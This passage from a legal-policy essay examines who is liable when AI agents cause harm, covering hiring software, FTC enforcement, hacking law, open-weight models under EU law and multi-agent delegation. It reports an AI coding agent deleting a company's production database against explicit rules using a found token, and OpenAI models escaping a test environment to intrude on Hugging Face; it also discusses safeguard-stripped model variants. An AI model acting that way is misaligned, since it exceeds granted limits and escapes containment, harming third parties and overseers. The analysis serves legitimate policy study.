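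A more consequential dispute concerns the software that employers use to sort job applications. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used screening tools from the software firm Workday, and was rejected every time. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he had applied. Mobley sued Workday rather than the employers, alleging discrimination based on race, age and disability. Workday replied that it was a software vendor and neither employed Mobley nor decided whom its clients hired. That defence matters because American anti-discrimination law mainly binds employers.

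In July 2024 Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, let the central claims in *Mobley v. Workday* go ahead. Anti-discrimination statutes cover an employer's "agents" as well as the employer, and in the ordinary legal sense an agent is someone to whom the employer has delegated its functions. Judge Lin found that Mobley had plausibly alleged that employers delegated the rejection of candidates to Workday's tools. By contrast, she said, the maker of a spreadsheet that an employer uses to sort candidates by its own criteria would not be an agent. She saw no basis in the statutes for treating delegation to software differently from delegation to a person, and thought that doing so could gut anti-discrimination law.

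The ruling allowed Mobley to try to prove that Workday discriminated, but did not find that it had. In May 2025 Judge Lin allowed the age claim to proceed on behalf of other applicants over 40. That group could be very large, because Workday told the court that its tools had rejected 1.1 billion applications in the period at issue.

The two cases are compatible, although one points towards the deployer and the other towards its supplier. The employers who used Workday's tools remain liable for their own hiring, and Judge Lin's theory adds the vendor as a second defendant. This matters for proof and control, because a rejected applicant sees one employer's decision at a time, whereas the vendor has the records of all of them and can change the tool for every client at once. The *respondeat superior* problem also largely disappears, because the agent in Judge Lin's reasoning is a company, with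 legal duties and assets. The theory would help an applicant much less if the employer had downloaded a free model and built its own screening tool, since there might be no vendor with a continuing role.

### The FTC and the hammer

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, can pursue unfair or deceptive business practices under Section 5 of the FTC Act. At a Reuters event in Austin on 25 September 2026, its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, rejected the idea that AI agents "break loose" and have wills of their own (Bolt, 2026, *The FTC Chairman Issues a Warning to AI Companies About ‘Rogue’ AI*). He said that in many of the cases where AI companies announced a loss of control, the audit trails showed that someone had instructed the agents to act as they did. He compared agents to tools and said that "the man who wielded the hammer" should suffer the consequences.

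Ferguson's conclusion still holds, although that account of the incidents is too simple. Brinsa (2026), in *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi*, describes a coding agent at PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses. In April 2026 the agent had a problem with its credentials, found an access token in an unrelated file, and used it to delete the company's production database in about nine seconds. Nobody had told it to delete anything, and it broke explicit safety rules that PocketOS had given it. But the token worked, the cloud platform didn't ask for confirmation, and, as Brinsa points out, the agent never exceeded the access people had given it.

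Brinsa also stresses that the chairman's remarks are an enforcement stance, with no rule or court decision behind them. The agency has started to act on it anyway. According to Zweifel-Keegan, in *A view from DC*, the FTC has opened a formal investigation into OpenAI, Anthropic and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. The investigation reportedly covers safety controls on agents and cases in which agents got out of their test environments. Zweifel-Keegan expects Ferguson's emphasis on audit trails to create a de facto standard that requires companies to record who authorised a task, what permissions the agent had and what limits applied. If so, fear of the FTC may lead American deployers to keep better logs than European ones do before Article 26 starts to apply.

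The position is less hostile to developers than the hammer remark suggests. In 2024 the FTC took action against Rytr, whose AI writing tool could generate fake consumer reviews. Ferguson, then an ordinary commissioner, dissented, and in December 2025 the agency set the order aside. According to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026), the agency reasoned that the complaint hadn't alleged that Rytr produced deceptive material itself, or that it knew or had reason to know that users would break the law with its tool. Together with the Austin remarks, this puts responsibility mainly on whoever directs the tool, usually the deployer. A developer would be responsible when it runs the agent itself, misleads customers about it or has reason to expect unlawful use.

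The FTC has also clashed with the states over who should answer for biased systems. Colorado's Artificial Intelligence Act, as the legislature passed it in 2024, required both developers and deployers of high-risk systems to use reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination. In July 2026 the FTC proposed a policy statement on AI companies that steer their systems away from accurate answers. An executive order had directed the agency to explain how Section 5 applies when developers alter outputs in response to state law (Inside Privacy, *FTC seeks comment on proposed policy statement addressing AI accuracy*, 2026). The proposal treats compliance with state law as one possible motive for unlawful steering (Reed Smith, *FTC proposes policy prohibiting deceptive steering of AI products and services*). It singles out Colorado's act for making AI companies liable for discriminatory outcomes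 that their customers cause.

A developer could then face a state penalty for not changing a model and a federal complaint for changing it. But an executive order or an agency's policy statement can't repeal a state statute. That takes an act of Congress or a court ruling that the state law conflicts with federal law or the Constitution. California's AB 316 is also a less likely target than Colorado's act, because it doesn't require anyone to change what a model produces.

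### Hacking without a hacker

Treating an agent as a tool, like a hammer, is hardest in criminal law. In July 2026 several OpenAI models broke out of a closed test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for download. OpenAI had been testing their hacking skills with some safeguards reduced, but had not told them to attack Hugging Face. Alston & Bird note that a person who knowingly did the same would have committed a crime under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US hacking statute.

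The statute is hard to apply to AI agents because it covers someone who *intentionally* accesses a computer without authorisation. The law professor Paul Ohm made this point to a Senate subcommittee in September, Zweifel-Keegan reports. Ohm accepts that agents' actions are not independent of their creators, but thinks that hacking laws are badly equipped to extend liability to them. The models at Hugging Face had no intent that the law recognises, and the people at OpenAI, who did, apparently meant the models to stay in the test environment.

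Three lawyers at the firm Ballard Spahr see a way around this in the statute's provision on reckless damage. In *AI Gone Rogue*, Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026) argue that a company may be consciously disregarding a known risk if it disables safeguards on a highly capable model, tells it to exploit software flaws and leaves it some connection to the internet. They also cite *United States v. Morris* (1991), in which an appeals court upheld the conviction of a man whose self-replicating program spread across university, government and military computers without further direction from him.

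Both arguments are weaker than they look, because each still depends on intentional access. The recklessness provision applies to a person who "intentionally accesses a protected computer without authorization", so recklessness is enough for the damage but not for the access. In *Morris*, the court held that it was enough that Morris meant his program to get into the computers, even though he had not wanted to damage them. A company whose agent enters a stranger's system against the company's wishes is in a different position. Prosecutors might reply that OpenAI intended its models to break into some system, and that the victim's identity matters little. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that no court has yet decided how to measure intent when an AI system carries out the intrusion.

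They advise companies to record each decision to reduce safeguards, along with the risk assessment behind it and the names of those who approved it, because a documented analysis can help defeat a charge of recklessness. This partly answers the worry that a company's own evidence of risk will later be used against it, since a company that looked for the danger and took it seriously is in a better position than one that avoided looking.

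President Trump ordered the attorney general in June 2026 to prioritise hacking cases that involve AI agents, but the order doesn't change what prosecutors must prove. A private lawsuit may test the question sooner. Liu (2026), in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*, reports that Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI on 29 September under California's computer-access law. The group seeks no money, only an injunction barring OpenAI and its agents from entering other people's systems without permission. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit". California's statute punishes those who access computers *knowingly*, so the court may face a similar question about whose knowledge counts.

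Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, told Bloomberg in remarks reported by Stanciuc that current law may leave nobody liable when an agent does something that would be criminal if a person did it. Bills now before Congress would partly close this gap by placing more of the burden on developers.

Civil law only partly closes the gap. Suppose the travel firm tells an agent to find out what its rivals charge, and the agent uses a stolen password to read a competitor's unpublished prices. If an employee had done this to please the boss, the employee would have committed a crime, and the competitor could probably also make the firm pay under *respondeat superior*. When an agent does it, nobody intended the break-in, and there is no employee whose wrongdoing the firm could be liable for. The competitor can still sue for negligence, and will have a good case if the firm gave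 the agent unrestricted internet access and never checked what it did. But if the firm had chosen a well-tested agent, forbidden it to use other people's credentials and monitored it sensibly, the competitor might have no claim against anyone, even if the intrusion was fully logged and the firm could afford to pay damages.

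## What changes when anyone can download the model?

The travel firm has so far rented its model from the AI company that trained it, which could see the firm's traffic, close its account or replace the model overnight. A downloaded model has no such supplier. How much this matters to the customer depends largely on who downloaded it.

### The travel firm runs a downloaded model

Suppose the travel firm downloads an open-weight model, runs it on its own machines and connects it to the reservation system. The assistant misreads the same request and cancels the same $2,000 trip. The customer's position barely changes, because the firm's name is still on the website and the firm still has the log, the saved chat and enough money to pay her.

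The firm even gains more control over the system, because it can now retrain the model. When it rented, it could change only what surrounded the model. It also keeps an exact copy of the version that made the mistake, so an expert could repeat the customer's request and see how often the model gets it wrong. With a rented model, the developer may have changed the version by the time anyone tries to test it.

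When the firm downloads the model, it has a licence that usually disclaims responsibility instead of a contract with an AI company, and it has to install any fixes itself. It may also weaken the model's safeguards by accident if it adapts the model. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) warn in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that further training can do this even when the data is ordinary and harmless. If the firm trains the model on its old booking conversations, it takes on part of the developer's job, and reasonable care would presumably include testing the result.

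### An unknown person runs the same model

Now suppose an unknown person downloads the model and runs it as an agent on a home computer. The agent gets into the customer's account on the travel firm's website and cancels her trip. The person may have told it to do this, or may have told it to look for cheap hotel rooms and then left it unattended.

All four conditions may now fail. The customer can see only that somebody used her account. Any record of the agent's instructions is on the computer of that person, who can delete it. Nobody else can correct the agent or switch it off, and the person may have no money. If the model were closed, its developer would have a record of the session and could shut the account once somebody complained. That wouldn't guarantee a better outcome, because the same person might have opened the account under a false name.

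The person may still leave traces. The travel firm may have logged a network address that leads the police to a household. Tse and colleagues add that the largest open-weight models take substantial computing power and skill to run, so mainly well-resourced people can misuse them. Someone who rents that computing power leaves a trail through their account with the host, but someone who runs a smaller model on a home computer does not.

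The customer might also have a claim against the travel firm if its website was badly protected. That could get her $2,000 back, but it would not stop the agent from moving on to another website.

### What does a developer give up?

When people use a model through its developer's servers, the developer can check who its customers are, look for misuse, filter what goes in and out, and suspend anyone who breaks its rules. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, explain why none of these controls work reliably once the weights are public. The developer can still write rules for use into a licence, and the travel firm has a reason to obey them because it has a reputation to protect. But the developer cannot see when a stranger running the model on their own computer breaks those rules.

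The developer also loses the ability to patch or recall the model. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the earlier version. It could not do the same with its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b. It could publish a better version or take down its own page, but existing copies would keep working. Casper and colleagues report that gpt-oss-120b had over 3 million downloads a month from Hugging Face. One company's servers may download the same files many times, so this is not a count of users, but it gives a rough idea of how widely a recall would have to reach.

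Many of the copies in circulation differ from the original. Casper and colleagues count thousands of open-weight text models tuned specifically to disable safeguards. For gpt-oss alone, *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, by Petropoulos, Özcan and Reddel, reports hundreds of versions without safeguards. These counts measure how available such models are, not how much harm they do. The evidence of harm is stronger for image models. Casper and colleagues report that altered open-weight models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material.

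The risk also depends on what the models can do. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) puts open models six months to a year behind the best closed ones, citing the research institute Epoch AI and the International AI Safety Report 2026. The underlying measurements are from 2025 or earlier, so the gap may have changed. The gap also varies by task. When OpenAI tested its open model gpt-oss-120b before release on practical biology knowledge relevant to weapons, it scored only 1.2 percentage points below the company's best closed model.

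If the estimate is roughly right, an ability that a company now offers only to customers it can monitor will be available to unknown people within about a year. The delay gives banks, software companies and governments some time to prepare, but it doesn't restore the developer's control.

A developer can still take precautions before release, such as removing dangerous material from the training data so that the model never learns it. Casper and colleagues describe a filtering method that used less than 1% of the computing power needed to train the model, although it also removed many harmless documents. Filtering has had mixed results, and one attempt to apply it to gpt-oss was ineffective. Defences added after the main training have so far held up poorly in tests by outsiders.

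Few developers report taking many of these precautions. Casper and colleagues examined the documentation of ten widely downloaded model families from 2025. Six described some safety-related data selection, and only gpt-oss came with tests of what the model could do after someone modified it maliciously. None mentioned training the model to resist tampering, releasing it in stages, or using methods to trace copies. Developers may have taken precautions they didn't report, but a court or regulator would find little in these documents to help judge how careful they were.

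### What does the AI Act require of developers who release weights?

Linux Foundation Europe's *What Open Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act* lists four exemptions for open-source AI in the Act. The broadest covers complete AI systems. *Article 2*, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, exempts a system released under a free and open-source licence unless the system is high-risk, involves a banned practice or falls under the transparency rules. This doesn't help the travel firm, because it isn't giving its assistant away and has to tell customers that they are dealing with AI in any case.

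For general-purpose models the exemption is narrower. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the developer of an open model may be exempt from keeping technical documentation for the authorities, supplying documentation to companies that build on the model, and, if based outside the EU, appointing a representative there. The developer must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the model's training data.

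The exemption doesn't apply if the model poses what the Act calls systemic risk. The Act presumes this for any model whose training took more than 10^25 computing operations, and the Commission can designate others. Developers of these models must assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and secure the model, even if they give the weights away. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers who don't comply.

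A developer also loses the exemption if its licence allows only research use, forbids redistribution or requires companies with many users to get a separate licence, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). The licence may include proportionate safety restrictions. Charging for the model or for related support also ends the exemption, according to recital 103 (in the copy published by the data protection consultancy DATUREX), but uploading a model to a public site doesn't by itself count as making money from it.

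The Commission justifies the exemption partly on the ground that open models are already transparent, but the travel firm can't tell from a file of billions of numbers that the model confuses changes with cancellations. The firm would have to learn this from whatever usage information the developer publishes, or from its own tests.

High-risk systems get more protection on paper. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25* requires component suppliers to have a written agreement with the system's provider on the information and help they will give. Suppliers of open-source tools are exempt, unless the tool is a general-purpose model. If the travel firm built its job-applicant software on a downloaded model, it would need a written agreement with the model's developer. It is hard to see how a developer could sign one with every such firm when it doesn't know who has the model.

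### When does someone who alters a model become responsible for it?

Under the AI Act, someone who modifies a general-purpose model can become the provider of the modified version. The Commission's guidelines limit this to changes that significantly affect the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Their rough test is whether the modification used more than a third of the computing power that went into training the original.

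Suppose training the original model took 3 × 10^24 operations. Anyone who modifies it becomes a provider if the modification uses more than 10^24. If the travel firm trains the model further on a few thousand booking conversations, it might use about 10^19 operations, which is 100,000 times below the threshold. The European Commission acknowledges that few modifications currently reach the threshold. Modifiers who do reach it have to document only their changes, unless the original model posed systemic risk, in which case the heavier duties also apply.

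The threshold spares small companies excessive paperwork, but it measures the computing power used to modify a model, not how dangerous the modification is. Disabling a model's safeguards can take very little computing power, so the people who made the thousands of altered variants will generally fall far below the threshold. The guidelines aren't binding, and the significant-change test could in principle catch a small but dangerous modification. Even so, a developer who reads the guidelines will reasonably conclude that the Commission isn't looking for people who make such modifications.

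Under the separate rules for high-risk systems, a deployer can become the provider just by changing a system's purpose. These rules are difficult to apply to general-purpose agents. Schnurr (2026), in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, imagines a company that gives all its staff a general assistant, which the personnel department then uses to summarise CVs and compare candidates. It isn't clear whether this makes the company the provider of a high-risk hiring system. It is even less clear when an agent takes up such a task without being told to, because Article 25 is written on the assumption that a person decided to change the purpose.

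In practice, none of this affects the unknown person running such an agent. A hobbyist is exempt from deployer duties, and a regulator would have to find anyone who runs the agent for profit before it could enforce them.

### Who pays for damage by an open model?

The AI Act gives the customer no compensation, so whether she gets any depends on liability law. The European Union's Product Liability Directive applies to products that reach the market after 8 December 2026. It excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. A student who publishes a small model as a hobby therefore isn't strictly liable for what it does.

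It is unclear whether a company that gives away its weights is supplying them commercially. The recitals in EU Monitor treat software as commercial if the supplier charges for it, or asks for personal data that it uses for more than improving the software. They also treat some free products as commercial, such as those supplied as part of a sponsoring campaign. *Beyond the binary*, a report by the think tank Centre for Future Generations (CFG), notes that some developers may release weights to boost demand for their other products. This looks more like a sponsoring campaign than a hobby, but courts have not yet ruled on it.

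If the model does count as non-commercial, responsibility moves to the business that builds it into a product. This can make a deployer easier to sue, as with the landlord whose AI agent turned off the heating. When he bought a finished agent, his tenant generally had to prove that he was at fault. If he downloads a model and builds the agent himself, he appears to become a manufacturer, because the directive's definition includes anyone who develops a product for their own use. The tenant could then hold him strictly liable for a defect.

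The directive also treats a person who substantially modifies a product as its manufacturer, if the original maker had no control over the change and the modifier then supplies the product or puts it to use commercially. The directive sets no compute threshold for such changes. Where product safety rules set no test of their own, a modification is substantial if it changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the original maker didn't foresee in its risk assessment, and creates a new hazard or raises the risk. A company that sold a model with its safeguards disabled could therefore be a manufacturer under the directive without being a provider under the AI Act. It could escape liability by proving that the defect was in a part it hadn't changed. A hobbyist who uploads the same variant for free would probably fall outside the directive.

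Releasing weights may also shorten how long the original developer is liable. A company that hosts its model stays liable for later defects because it can still update the model, but a company that has released the weights can argue that its control ended on the day of release. That argument may fail, because the directive counts the ability to supply updates as control, and the developer can still publish a new version. But the recitals excuse a manufacturer when the owner fails to install an update. Developers may therefore have a poor incentive to reduce their liability by giving up the means to correct their mistakes.

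The directive still doesn't cover a purely financial loss such as the cancelled trip, however the firm obtained its model. For the customer, the options look roughly like this:

| | Firm rents the model | Firm downloads the model | Unknown person downloads it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can she find the responsible party? | Yes | Yes | Perhaps, with police help |
| Can she prove its part? | Yes, from the firm's records | Yes, and experts can rerun the same model | Only with access to the person's computer or other records |
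| Who can change or stop the system? | The firm and the developer | The firm | The unknown person |
| Can the responsible party pay? | Yes | Yes | Unknown |
| Whom can she sue? | The firm, under her contract | The firm, under her contract | Perhaps the firm, if its security was poor |

The directive allows member states to use a special fund to compensate victims of defective products when no one can be held liable, as may happen when an unknown person's agent injures someone or destroys property. It doesn't require them to set one up. The victim would still need to show that a defective product caused the damage, and an agent that did exactly what a criminal told it to do may not be defective.

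### The case for open release

Defenders of open weights can point to the middle column of that table. Businesses deploy AI under their own names, keep records and own assets. If they cause most of the harm, the usual approach to accountability will work for most victims, whether the model is open or closed.

*Responsibility follows control* develops this argument from Buytaert's experience with Drupal. Anyone can run a website on Drupal's free code, and if the site is fraudulent, its owner is responsible for the fraud. The Drupal project is responsible for what it controls, such as fixing security flaws and warning users about them. Buytaert would divide responsibility for AI the same way. Developers would answer for testing and the decision to release a model, download sites for recording where each model came from and keeping its files intact, product builders for permissions, and users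 for deliberate misuse. Traffic law already works like this, with separate rules for carmakers, drivers and the bars that serve drivers alcohol.

Openness can also improve accountability. Outside researchers can check a developer's claims about an open model against the model itself, and some kinds of safety research need direct access to the weights. Tse and colleagues add that defenders can run open models on their own systems to find security flaws and respond to attacks, without depending on a few suppliers or sending them sensitive data. Z.AI, which co-wrote that framework, publishes open-weight models, so it has a commercial interest in this conclusion, but the benefits are real. For example, a hospital may have good reasons not to send patient records to another company's servers.

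The remaining risk should be measured as marginal risk, the danger a model adds to what people can already do with existing tools. Zhang credits the concept to Kapoor and colleagues (2024). If fraudsters using search engines, closed models and older open models already cause $100 million of losses a year, and a new open model would raise this to $102 million, its release adds $2 million. The benefits of the release should be weighed against that $2 million, because blaming the new model for all $102 million would justify banning almost any useful tool.

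Buytaert accepts that a government may sometimes have to block a release, but only with clear evidence that the model would make catastrophic harm much easier than existing tools do and that blocking it would meaningfully reduce the danger. A ban in one country achieves little if people can download an equally capable model from another. As of July 2026, Buytaert had seen no public evidence that any open-weight model had made catastrophic harm much easier, but thought one eventually would.

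The claim that openness favours defenders is the weakest part of this case. Zhang points out that a defender has to guard against every flaw, while an attacker needs only one. Zhang also notes that early polling of experts suggests attackers may benefit more, at least in the short term. Defenders then have to install the fix, which can take much longer than finding the flaw.

### What does irreversibility add?

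A developer can release a closed model's weights at any time, but cannot recall them once people have downloaded them. Buytaert calls this the strongest argument for restricting a release. This irreversibility makes mistakes more serious, even if they are no more likely.

Suppose there is a 5% chance that a model has a hidden flaw that would cause $1 million of harm a month. If the developer hosts the model and withdraws it after one month, the expected harm is $50,000. If it releases the weights and people go on using the flawed copies for five years, the expected harm is $3 million. In the Hand formula, the probability of harm (P) is the same but the loss (L) is 60 times larger, so reasonable care should include far more testing before a release of weights than before an ordinary update to a hosted model.

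Zhang quotes the machine learning professor David Krueger, who told Canada's House of Commons that current tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but not that it is safe. People may also find ways to get more out of a model after its release. A developer can respond by tightening access to a hosted model, but anyone assessing an open model has to anticipate years of improvements in the tools around it.

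Marginal risk is also harder to judge over a series of releases, because each model becomes part of the baseline for the next and its developer cannot withdraw it. If each of ten models raises the expected harm by 5% over its predecessor, each increase looks minor, but together they add 63%. OpenAI concluded that gpt-oss was no more dangerous than models already available, according to Petropoulos and colleagues, who call this comparison a moving target. Within weeks, DeepSeek and Alibaba released open models of similar capability without publishing comparable tests.

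Irreversibility also complicates the principle that responsibility follows control. The travel firm controls what its assistant may do, so it makes sense to hold the firm responsible. In the case of the unknown person's agent, the developer was the last identifiable party to control the model, when it released the weights. Buytaert's principle implies that the developer should answer for that decision, at least where it could foresee the misuse. It is harder to say whether the developer should also pay for the resulting harm, because the threat of large damages might end open release.

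Releasing a model in stages would preserve some of the benefits. A developer can first offer the model through its own servers, watch what people do with it, and publish the weights once serious problems have had time to appear. The public would get open access a few months later. This wouldn't reveal every flaw, and someone planning a crime has good reason to wait for the download, but the developer would catch mistakes like the one in GPT-4o while it could still correct them.

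### Can investigators tell which model it was?

Even if the developer can't watch what people do with its model, investigators might be able to work backwards from the harm. Casper and colleagues review three kinds of method for establishing a model's provenance, meaning where it came from.

Watermarking gives a model a hidden mark, either an unusual behaviour that a tester can trigger or a pattern in the weights. Some marks survive considerable tampering, but many that label a model's output can no longer be detected after the ordinary changes people make to open models. Heritage inference compares the weights of different models to infer which descends from which. Testing whether one model is independent of another takes little computation, but mapping everything on a site like Hugging Face would take millions of comparisons. These comparisons also work less well when somebody has merged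 several models or is trying to hide a model's origin. Cryptographic proof of training would let a developer show how it made a model, but it still requires too much computation for large models.

These methods are most useful when investigators already have the suspect model. If the landlord's heating agent runs on a variant he downloaded from a small company, investigators could use heritage inference to find out which model the company started from. Comparing the two models could then help a court decide whether the defect was in the original or came from the company's changes, and so which manufacturer should pay.

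They are much less useful for identifying an unknown person. The customer has no copy of the weights, only a line in the travel firm's log, and an agent that clicks through a website may leave no text to check for a watermark. Some newer techniques need only a model's outputs, but even a perfect match would identify a file that anyone could have downloaded. A developer could mark each copy differently if it gave copies to named recipients, but everyone who downloads a public model gets the same mark. If the model is a hammer, as in FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson's comparison, provenance can identify its make but not who used it. To find the user, investigators need records that connect the agent to a person, such as a payment, a network address or an account with a host that checks its customers.

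## Who answers when one agent hands work to another?

An agent chain can leave a victim without a clear defendant even when every company in it can be identified, keeps records and has money. The companies' agents may each act reasonably but cause harm together, and each company can then blame the others.

### How does an agent divide a task?

A coordinating agent, or orchestrator, breaks a request into parts and passes them to other agents. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a financial report. One agent searches for market news and company filings, another extracts revenue and income figures from the filings, and a third writes code to analyse the trend. The orchestrator then combines the results into a report that none of the agents could have produced alone.

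In simple systems, a programmer decides in advance which agent does what. Accountability gets harder when the orchestrator chooses its helpers while it is running. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) proposes a way to do this. Under this proposal, the orchestrator considers how critical and complex the task is, and keeps dividing any part whose result would be too hard to check. It then advertises the parts on a market where agents bid for them, and weighs cost, speed and evidence of skill before accepting a bid. The winning agent may have permission to divide its part again and hire other agents.

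Much of that market is still a proposal, but companies' agents can already work together. Srinivasan (2026), in a blog post for the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal*, notes that Google's Agent2Agent protocol and Anthropic's Model Context Protocol define how agents communicate across company boundaries. When an orchestrator picks its helpers this way, no human has chosen the combination that does the job, and the deployer may not know which agents worked on its behalf. But someone at the travel firm first has to let its assistant use outside agents, and could limit it to an approved list.

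### Three agents cancel a trip

Suppose the customer again asks to move her hotel stay by one night, which this time costs $60 more. The travel firm's assistant asks a payment company's agent to charge her card. The payment agent finds a third firm's fraud-screening agent in an online directory and asks it to check the card. Because the customer is abroad, the screening agent holds the charge for an hour. The payment agent reports "payment not confirmed", without an amount. The assistant treats the whole trip as unpaid and cancels it under the travel firm's rule for unpaid bookings, and the customer loses her $2,000.

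Each step was defensible. Holding an unusual charge is a normal precaution, the payment agent's report was true, and many travel firms cancel unpaid bookings. The harm came from the combination, because "payment" meant $60 to one agent and $2,000 to another.

### Can the law pick out the responsible company?

Srinivasan considers three legal routes and finds problems with all of them. The first is a doctrine in American product liability law under which the maker of a sound part generally isn't liable for a defective product that somebody else assembled, unless the maker played a substantial role in the product's design. Srinivasan argues that this assumes fixed parts that somebody chose in advance. With agents, a court would have to decide whether the orchestrator's developer "assembled" a product whose parts it never specified.

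This route wouldn't help the customer anyway, because product liability generally excludes purely financial losses in both the United States and the EU. It matters more to a tenant whose landlord uses an AI agent to run the heating. Suppose that agent asks a weather agent for the outside temperature, and the weather agent gets the answer "14" from a third firm's agent. The third firm's documentation says it reports in Fahrenheit, but the heating agent reads the number as Celsius and turns off the boilers because it thinks the evening is mild. The temperature is actually −10°C, and the pipes burst.

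The third firm's agent worked as documented. But the heating agent's developer had designed it to act on readings from unfamiliar sources without checking the units, and a court could reasonably call that a design defect. Letting software choose its own parts is a design decision, so the doctrine may work better here than Srinivasan expects.

Agency law is another possible basis for liability, but the main obstacle to applying *respondeat superior* is that software isn't an employee. Srinivasan argues that the doctrine requires a principal who authorised the agent's specific actions, and that the chain of authority breaks when agents delegate across companies. That overstates the requirement, since an employer can be liable even for methods it had forbidden.

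Agency law has a clear rule for delegation among people. Section 3.15 of the *Restatement (Third) of Agency* defines a subagent as a person whom an agent appoints to do work the agent has agreed to do for a principal. The agent needs actual or apparent authority to make the appointment, and is responsible to the principal for what the subagent does. If a human travel agent appoints a local agent who books the wrong week, the travel agent must answer to the client for the mistake.

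The payment company might be the travel firm's agent in this sense, and the screening firm a subagent, but a computer program can't be either. Agency requires one party to act on another's behalf and under its control, so a company that sells the same online service to thousands of clients may just be a supplier. If two programs made the deal in half a second, a court will also have little evidence of what their companies agreed to.

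The customer could instead sue all three companies in negligence as joint wrongdoers. Srinivasan thinks a plaintiff in this position faces a nearly impossible task, because most multi-agent systems don't record what passed between agents at each hand-off. The customer would have to show that each company was careless and that its carelessness contributed to her loss, but she may not have to show how much each contributed.

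Suppose a court finds the travel firm 50% at fault, the payment company 30% and the screening firm 20%, and the screening firm has since closed. Where the law makes wrongdoers jointly and severally liable, the customer can collect the full $2,000 from the travel firm, which then has to pursue the others. Where each wrongdoer pays only its own share, she gets $1,600.

California's AB 316 stops all three companies from arguing that the AI acted autonomously, but it doesn't determine which of them pays. Srinivasan suggests that legislators settle this with joint and several liability, proportional fault, or a presumption that the orchestrator's developer is primarily responsible unless it can show otherwise.

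The presumption would be easy for victims to use, but it may place responsibility on the wrong company. For example, if a deployer gives a well-designed orchestrator a company credit card and no list of approved suppliers, the deployer has made a riskier choice than the developer that sold it.

### Holding the first company to the result

The customer can avoid most of these problems by claiming under her contract with the travel firm, which sold her the trip and then cancelled it. She can do this whichever agents the firm used. Similarly, a homeowner whose new roof leaks calls the builder, who can take it up with the roofer.

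Tomašev and colleagues apply the same principle to agents. If A delegates to B and B delegates to C, A has no contract with C. A therefore holds B liable for the whole task, even if C is at fault, and B seeks compensation from C under their own agreement.

This reply satisfies the four conditions in the travel case, just as it did when the firm's assistant worked alone. The customer only has to prove that the firm cancelled a trip she had paid for. The firm can prevent a repeat by adding a confirmation step, without changing anyone else's agent, because that step would have worked whatever the payment and screening agents reported. And a firm that expects to pay for harm caused anywhere in the chain has a reason to choose its suppliers carefully and demand records from them.

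The principle is less useful to a stranger. Suppose the screening agent confuses the customer with another man of the same name and reports that other man as a fraudster, and his bank freezes his account. He has no contract with any of the three companies and may never have heard of the travel firm. To hold whoever started the chain responsible, he has to trace it back from the bank.

It can also be unfair to hold the person who started the chain responsible. If the customer had used her own AI assistant to contact the travel firm's assistant, she would have started the chain and so would be responsible under this rule. It makes more sense to hold responsible the first business that took on the task for payment. Tomašev and colleagues accept that it may be unreasonable to expect a human user to check agents several steps down the chain.

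Even when the customer gets her money easily, the travel firm may struggle to make the payment company share the cost. To do that, the firm has to show what each agent asked for and received. If it can't, the payment company has little financial reason to write clearer messages.

### How quickly does the proof disappear?

Record-keeping problems grow with the length of a chain. Suppose investigators can reconstruct any one hand-off with probability 0.95, independently of the others. They can then reconstruct all ten hand-offs in a chain with probability 0.95^10, or about 0.60.

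| Number of hand-offs | Chance of reconstructing all of them at 0.95 each | At 0.99 each |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| 5 | 0.77 | 0.95 |
| 10 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| 20 | 0.36 | 0.82 |

These probabilities are invented. To have a 95% chance of reconstructing a whole ten-step chain, each hand-off would need about a 99.5% chance of being reconstructible.

Independence is also a strong assumption. If one company's logging system covers all ten hand-offs and either works or fails as a whole, the chance stays at 0.95. Logging failures are more likely to be independent in chains that cross many companies, since each company chooses what to record and how long to keep it. But a victim doesn't always need the whole chain. The customer needs only the travel firm's part, while the man with the frozen account may need every link between his bank and the company he wants to sue.

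### Can anyone tell which agent failed?

Even a complete record may not make clear which agent was at fault. Software researchers call the search for the responsible agent and step "failure attribution", and have tested whether AI models can do it.

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, collected 184 failures from 127 systems of cooperating agents in a dataset called Who&When. Three human experts identified the decisive error in each failure, the earliest mistake whose correction would have led to success. This took them about 84 hours altogether, or 27 minutes per failure, and they were uncertain about 15% to 30% of their initial answers. When AI models looked for the same errors in the logs, the best results were 53.5% for naming the right agent and 14.2% for finding the right step.

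Naming the agent at fault is easier than identifying the faulty step because the same agent may act many times in one run. As *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) explains, a model can therefore choose the wrong step and still name the right agent. For liability, the agent matters most at first because it points to a company. But the victim may also have to prove that the company was careless, which depends on what its agent did at a particular step.

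The results also vary greatly between systems. *AgenTracer* (2025) reports that GPT-4.1 identified the step responsible for the failure in about 30% of the Who&When cases from automatically generated teams of agents, but in only 3% of those from a hand-built system.

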